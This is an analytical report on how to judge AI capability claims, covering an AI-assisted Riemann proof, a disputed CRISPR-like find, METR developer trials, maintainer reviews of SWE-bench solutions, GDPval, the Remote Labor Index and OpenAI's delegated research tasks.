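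Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, concludes that current AI could not have solved the problem alone. Alpöge's account supports the claim that his guidance mattered, since he had prepared for this problem since his student days, but it doesn't show that the guidance was necessary. To test that, someone would have to give Claude the same problem with less help and publish the result. The August discovery is the nearest thing to such a test. Claude had been asked about the Riemann hypothesis itself, and Anthropic says Claude couldn't resolve the hypothesis but found the smaller result as a by-product.

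That episode also matters for counting attempts, because it means at least one had failed three months earlier. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that one could reasonably ask whether AI's earlier successes were just famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But this objection about selection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis than to any other problem on the list, because people had for decades named it as the problem to watch.

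It is still unclear which kind of creativity the proof shows. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that solving the problem would probably take either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. These are close to two of Boden's kinds of creativity, changing the rules and combining ideas. Alpöge's account suggests that the proof is a combination, though he also calls one of its two ideas "new and shocking".

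*An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, by the neuroscientist Tony Zador, tries to measure how much a proof combines different fields of mathematics. Zador compared five Lean proofs: the Riemann proof, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and three proofs that people had found. He sorted their steps into 35 fields and counted how often a step in one field relied on a step in another. The Riemann proof covered the most fields, 12, and had the largest share of links between fields, 29%. Zador concludes that it needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell.

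The measurement fits the idea of a wide-ranging combination, but it is weak evidence. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, had the steps sorted automatically, largely by file name. Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026) also reports that Alpöge has admitted the code is full of junk. Unnecessary code doesn't make a proof wrong, but it could easily change how many fields the proof seems to involve. For now, it is safer to accept Williams's verdict that the proof is too long and rough to tell whether it contains new ideas.

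### The CRISPR-like system

The checks are less conclusive outside mathematics. CRISPR is a defence that bacteria use against viruses. It stores fragments of a virus's DNA and guides enzymes to cut matching DNA when the virus returns. Biologists have adapted it to edit genes. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its AI agents had discovered an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses, which appeared to belong to a system resembling CRISPR. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours.

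Anyone with access to the databases can confirm that the pattern exists, but it takes laboratory experiments to find out whether it does anything like what CRISPR does. As of early October nobody knew its function, so the value of the find was uncertain, even if it was new.

Whether it is new is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told Hunt that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

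Both accounts could be true. Two groups that search the same public databases for the same sort of pattern may well find the same thing. If so, the discovery was new to Claude but not to the world, like the child's discovery about odd numbers. A literature search like the one that exposed the Erdős claims wouldn't have found the Copenhagen work, because it was unpublished. Anthropic could resolve much of the doubt by publishing the full instructions it gave the agents, with dates, as it did for the sub-agent in August. If the instructions named the type of gene and the region to search, people had supplied most of the idea. The agents would deserve more of the credit if they were told only to look for anything unusual.

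Even on the most favourable reading, the find is an example of exploration. The agents used biologists' existing methods to look for new members of a known family, although no person could have read so many sequences in 21 hours.

### Whether search plus checking counts as creativity

Several of these results came from systems that try many approaches and keep what passes a check. Zador compares the Riemann proof with the chess computer Deep Blue, which won by searching far more moves than a person could. On this view, every theorem already follows from the axioms, and the AI found the proof by searching more widely. Some mathematicians call such proofs sterile because they settle a question without explaining it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

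Under the definition of creativity, however, a result only has to be new and valuable, whatever method produced it. People also try many ideas and discard most of them. These searches also can't be brute force in the literal sense. A proof of 50 steps with ten plausible choices at each step has 10⁵⁰ possible routes, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need more than 200 trillion times the age of the universe to test them all. A system that finds a proof in hours or months must be very good at guessing which routes to try. The August sub-agent made 53 tool calls, and it changed its approach after finding out why its first one was empty.

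Looking where experts have stopped looking can be productive. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American that people had probably made little progress on the unit-distance problem because they believed Erdős was right. Quanta Magazine reports that AI helped find an object that an influential 1996 paper had said couldn't exist. Mathematicians now think that paper was wrong. Finding the object was exploration in Boden's sense, because it corrected a mistake about what the existing rules allow rather than changing the rules.

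The better objection is that a system that needs an outside judge has shown that it can produce new things, but not that it can recognise which of them are good. In mathematics, the system used Lean to check which of its attempts succeeded, and people had already decided that the problem was worth solving. The research ideas in the 2025 study had no such check, and they lost their lead once someone tried them. Boden wrote in 1998 that the ultimate proof of machine creativity would be a program whose ideas at first perplexed people and which then persuaded them of their value. The Unique Games proof has perplexed people, but so far the only persuasive evidence has come from Lean, and it shows only that the proof is correct.

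In his lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI*, which McBurnett also quotes, Tao argues that mathematicians should give less credit for the first proof of a result and more for its "right proof", the one that makes clear why it is true. This suggests that an AI system would make further progress by turning the 17 million lines into an argument that specialists could learn from and use elsewhere, which checking alone can't produce.

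A tester can check whether a model succeeds through good judgement or just by making many attempts. The model would rank its ideas for solving each problem before any proof goes to the checker, and the tester would then try all of them. Suppose the model lists 20 ideas for each of 100 new problems, and 5% of all the ideas work. If its top choices also work 5% of the time, its ranking picks them no better than chance, and its successes come from having many tries. If the top choices work 40% of the time, the model can identify promising ideas before any outside check. The same test works for research ideas, with experiments in place of the checker, though each of the 2,000 trials would cost far more.

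## Comparing scores with work outside the test

A model could pass every check so far and still be little help with real work. If a benchmark score measures a useful ability, it should predict results that nobody optimised for. Universities check entrance exams this way, by looking at whether the students with the highest marks later got the best degrees. AI researchers can time people working with and without a model, ask its intended users whether they would accept its work, or give it jobs that clients have already paid someone to do.

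### Timing developers with and without AI

A randomised trial gives the clearest evidence of whether AI helps, because it randomly assigns when people can use it. In early 2025, METR ran one with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 fixes and improvements they wanted to make to projects they had worked on for about five years on average. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of the time.

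The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The models they used were among the best on coding benchmarks at the time, so high scores were a bad guide to how much the models would help with this work. One likely reason is that people who know a large project well can fix a problem faster than they can explain it to a model and correct the result. The trial also gives a reason to be cautious about testimonials, since the developers' estimate afterwards was wrong by almost 40 percentage points.

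The 19% figure is now out of date. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant who works on the LessWrong website's code finds it plausible that AI was a hindrance early in the trial, but much harder to believe that the models available a few months later were.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. It reported the results in a February update (METR, 2026).

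| Developers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than these estimates, because the study tended to miss the people and tasks that gained most from AI. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, and METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

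Leaving out a few tasks can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving will be 10%.

The developers' working time had also become hard to measure. Those who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, struggled to say how long each task had taken. Some produced better work in one condition than in the other. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to manual work.

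METR therefore considers the data very weak evidence of how much the speedup had grown, although its *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggests that newer models save developers a material amount of time. Neither the 19% slowdown nor the 4% saving is a usable estimate for current AI.

A new trial could give everyone the same tasks, which would stop developers from leaving tasks out but would be less like their real work. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would require many more people because developers differ so much, and the most enthusiastic AI users would be even less willing to join.

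Surveys are a cheaper way to measure how AI affects people's work. In one published in May, METR (2026) asked one question about how much AI had increased people's speed and three about how much it had increased the value of their work. The two increases can differ widely. Someone who uses AI to make a chart in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, but might never have thought the chart was worth ten hours. METR calls surveys a useful complement to other evidence but a flawed one, mainly because people find it hard to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

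### Code that passes the tests and fails the review

Automatic tests only partly measure the quality of finished work, and timing people doesn't measure it. In August 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from METR's first developer trial and then reviewed the code by hand. The model passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of its solutions was ready to merge into the project's main code. Common problems were missing documentation, too few new tests and untidy code. METR estimated that a developer would need another 20 to 30 minutes to fix even the solutions that had passed.

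In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four maintainers, who decide what code goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI solutions to tasks from three SWE-bench Verified projects. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests.

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also had them review human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so the baseline for judging the AI is 68%, not 100%. If they approved 34% of the AI's test-passing solutions, for example, a fairer estimate would be that half would fail, rather than two-thirds, because 34% is half of 68%.

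The agents in this study date from 2024 and 2025. They had only one attempt at each task, while a human contributor would normally get comments from the maintainer and revise the code. The results are good evidence that test scores overstate how much finished work an agent delivers, but they don't prove that the agents couldn't write acceptable code.

A reader judging a new model can ask for its approval rate as well as its test score. If the test score rises from 60% to 80% and the approval rate from 30% to 40%, useful output has grown by a third, as has the score. If the approval rate rises only to 31%, the model has mostly become better at passing tests.

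### Jobs that professionals do for money

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, goes beyond programming, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the expert's version with the AI's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie.

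The headline score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties, so an AI can score 50% and still do worse than the experts. For example, it would score 50% if it won 35 comparisons out of 100, tied 15 and lost 50. The judgements are also noisy, since the graders agreed with one another only about 71% of the time.

In the first GDPval results, GPT-4o scored 12.4%, GPT-5 38.8% and Claude Opus 4.1 47.6%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks and advertised its scores at model launches, so we can no longer assume that developers don't optimise for it. GDPval also leaves out much of what makes a job difficult, because the AI gets complete instructions and all the files it needs, and never has to ask the client what they meant.

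The Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 freelance projects, including animations, architectural plans and small video games. Each project comes with finished work by a freelancer, who took 29 hours and charged about $630 on average. Evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In the first results, the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240.

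The first results came out about a month apart, but the best score was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the freelance projects. The freelance projects are about four times as long, and many require video, sound or 3D models, which agents at the time could hardly produce or check. GDPval tasks mostly require documents, spreadsheets and slides. Depending on the choice of jobs, someone could have reported that autumn that AI could do half of professional work or almost none of it.

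A pass mark can also hide progress, because an agent gets zero whether it delivers a corrupt file or an almost acceptable logo. The Remote Labor Index therefore also compares the AI systems' work with each other, and ratings from those comparisons can rise long before the automation rate does. Developers have since replaced all the models that produced these scores, so the scores are a starting point for measuring progress rather than a description of current AI.

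### What OpenAI's researchers hand to their agents

AI companies now publish some figures about their own work, and that work is harder to prepare for than a benchmark. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed research tasks from staff without anyone stepping in.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
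|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents also failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a model after training.

These rates are well below what METR's time horizons would suggest. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two ranges, fitting METR's curve to the October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% horizon matches the one Naam calculated for OpenAI, which Faisal reports along with 9 minutes for Google. On METR's own tasks, GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about a work week, 18 times as long as the 2.2 hours from the October figures.

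Part of that difference may come from whose time is counted. METR times newcomers to a project. If OpenAI's hours are those of its own researchers, and those researchers are four times as fast as newcomers, the 2.2 hours would become about 9 on METR's scale. METR's figure would still be more than four times as high. Vague instructions could explain some of the remaining gap, and so could developers training their models on tasks like METR's.

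Naam also argues that AI is improving at real work much more slowly than influential forecasts predict. His argument is stronger at an 80% success rate than at 50%. The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. In seven months, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed.

The 50% figure seems more trustworthy because it is close to the range of tasks in the table, whereas the 80% figure is an extrapolation to tasks about a tenth as long. The 80% figure would also stay low for any model if about one in five delegated tasks were impossible as described. A doubling every five months is slower than the doubling every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, but still very fast.

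However, the growth may not all be due to better models. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed, and researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. To isolate the effect of better models, OpenAI could save a few hundred of the tasks its staff delegated in March and give them to the October models.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The table shows that, a month later, agents working alone still failed almost two-thirds of the delegated tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. An agent that can do a task lasting several days may not do so reliably.

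Some of the other figures measure use rather than results. Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase, but an agent can run all night and produce nothing of value. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically trade 40% of their team for three months' access to frontier agents. Such judgments can be mistaken, as they were in METR's first trial, where developers wrongly believed that AI had made them faster.

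### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

OpenAI's interviewees also criticised the agents' research judgement, meaning their sense of which questions and results matter. This is hard to test because there is no answer key. METR (2026) had seen the problem in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some hard software tasks that no public model METR had evaluated before had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first.

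In November, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks of this kind to METR's regular update on AI capabilities. In one, a model has to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its research. This takes some of the judgement described in this report, such as noticing that a task has a shortcut or that a score would be misleading. METR researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful.

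But METR's ratings had improved, from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5. Evidently, a design can clear METR's bar even if METR's staff wouldn't use it.

A human baseline would make this result easier to interpret. Researchers also discard many of their own ideas for evaluations. If METR would use one in five designs by experienced colleagues, it would reject all ten designs in a set of the same quality about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). METR could measure how far behind the models are by mixing their designs with human ones and having staff score them without knowing the source.

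In another task, the models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR has used a set of such arguments, called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), in several recent evaluations, including one of Opus 5.5 that it summarised in September (METR, 2026). LMCA contains over a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Testers can compare a model's ratings with those of human experts, but if the ratings differ, they can't be certain that the model is wrong. This would become a bigger problem if models got better at rating arguments than the experts.

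METR has too few judgement tasks to support a trend line like the one for time horizons. Faisal quotes Matt Putz of METR, who told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

### A growing chasm or a constant delay

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they think AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

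Models may do much better on benchmarks than on work outside them, because reinforcement learning works best on verifiable tasks and so should improve those skills fastest. Research is harder to verify, since it may take a year to find out whether a direction was a good one. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated in programming and mathematics, but warns that tasks that are harder to verify may not have shared in that acceleration. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor, asked about METR's new tasks, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

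Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that AI can be worse at something and still be improving at it quickly. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on harder-to-verify tasks. Verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer, and some of what models learn from verifiable tasks carries over to others. Todd grants that AI may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing, though probably still fast.

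Successive models' results on work without a simple answer key support Todd on the narrow point.

| Work | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Designing evaluations for METR | "Clearly below the bar" in late 2025 | "Borderline above the bar" in late 2026 |
| GDPval, wins or ties | 12.4% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 83.0% (GPT-5.4, 2026) |
| OpenAI's delegated tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% in March 2026 | 46% in October 2026 |

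AI is improving on all of these. The GDPval scores may partly reflect preparation for that test, and the delegated tasks may have become easier, but neither explanation clearly applies to the evaluation designs.

However, improvement on open-ended work doesn't rule out a chasm, because the gap in hours between open-ended and verifiable tasks can widen while AI improves at both, even if the delay in years stays the same. Suppose the time horizon is 40 hours on verifiable tasks, the horizon on open-ended tasks is two years behind, and both grow tenfold a year. The open-ended horizon is now 0.4 hours, so the gap is 39.6 hours. In a year the horizons will be 400 hours and 4 hours, and the gap will be 396 hours. Someone could then accurately report either that the gap has grown tenfold or that open-ended work is still two years behind.

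On OpenAI's delegated tasks, the 50% horizon was 51 minutes in March 2026, about the figure METR published for Claude 3.7 Sonnet 12 months earlier. By October 2026 it was 2.2 hours, close to METR's figure for GPT-5 14 months earlier. Real work at OpenAI was therefore roughly a year behind METR's tasks on both dates. The delay may have grown by two months, but with so few data points and a changing mix of tasks, that difference could easily be noise.

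This estimate fits Todd's picture better than it fits a chasm that AI can't cross. But many of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate are probably coding jobs with a checkable result. The delay could be much longer for choosing a research direction, and nobody has measured it. The disagreement is about how much skill at verifiable tasks carries over to such choices. A tester could check this by giving one developer's last five models the same open-ended tasks and having experts judge the results blind. If the newest model is far ahead on code but the experts can hardly tell its research plans from its predecessors', little has carried over.

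### When real work hides a gain in ability

Results from outside the test can also understate progress. A model may have become much more capable while the firms that use it see little benefit because of cost, poor tools or slow adoption.

Cost alone can keep a capable system out of most workplaces. The Rundown AI puts median agent use at OpenAI at $2,400 per researcher per day at list prices, or over half a million dollars in a working year. Udinmwen mentions bills of up to $23,000 a day. A hospital or school that can't pay such sums will report that AI has changed little, regardless of what the agents can do.

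AI may also speed up only one part of a job. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time a company needs to release a new product, and the rest goes on meetings, approvals and testing with customers. If AI halves the coding time, the release takes 15% less time. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the company couldn't save more than 30% without changing the rest of the process. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a similar argument about organisations. Slow economic change is therefore poor evidence of a gap in ability.

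Poor tools have a similar effect. An agent that can't open a 3D file will fail every architecture project in the Remote Labor Index, however much it knows about buildings. A benchmark harness that discards an agent's reasoning can hide most of the agent's skill, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

To separate ability from these obstacles, an evaluator can keep the people, tools and budget the same and change only the model. Suppose an insurance company's staff review 100 letters to customers from an old model and 100 from a new one, without knowing which model wrote each letter. They approve 30 of the old model's letters and 80 of the new model's. Customers still wait just as long for a reply, because a lawyer with a two-week backlog has to sign every letter. Waiting times alone would not show the new model's improvement, because the delay comes from a shortage of lawyers.
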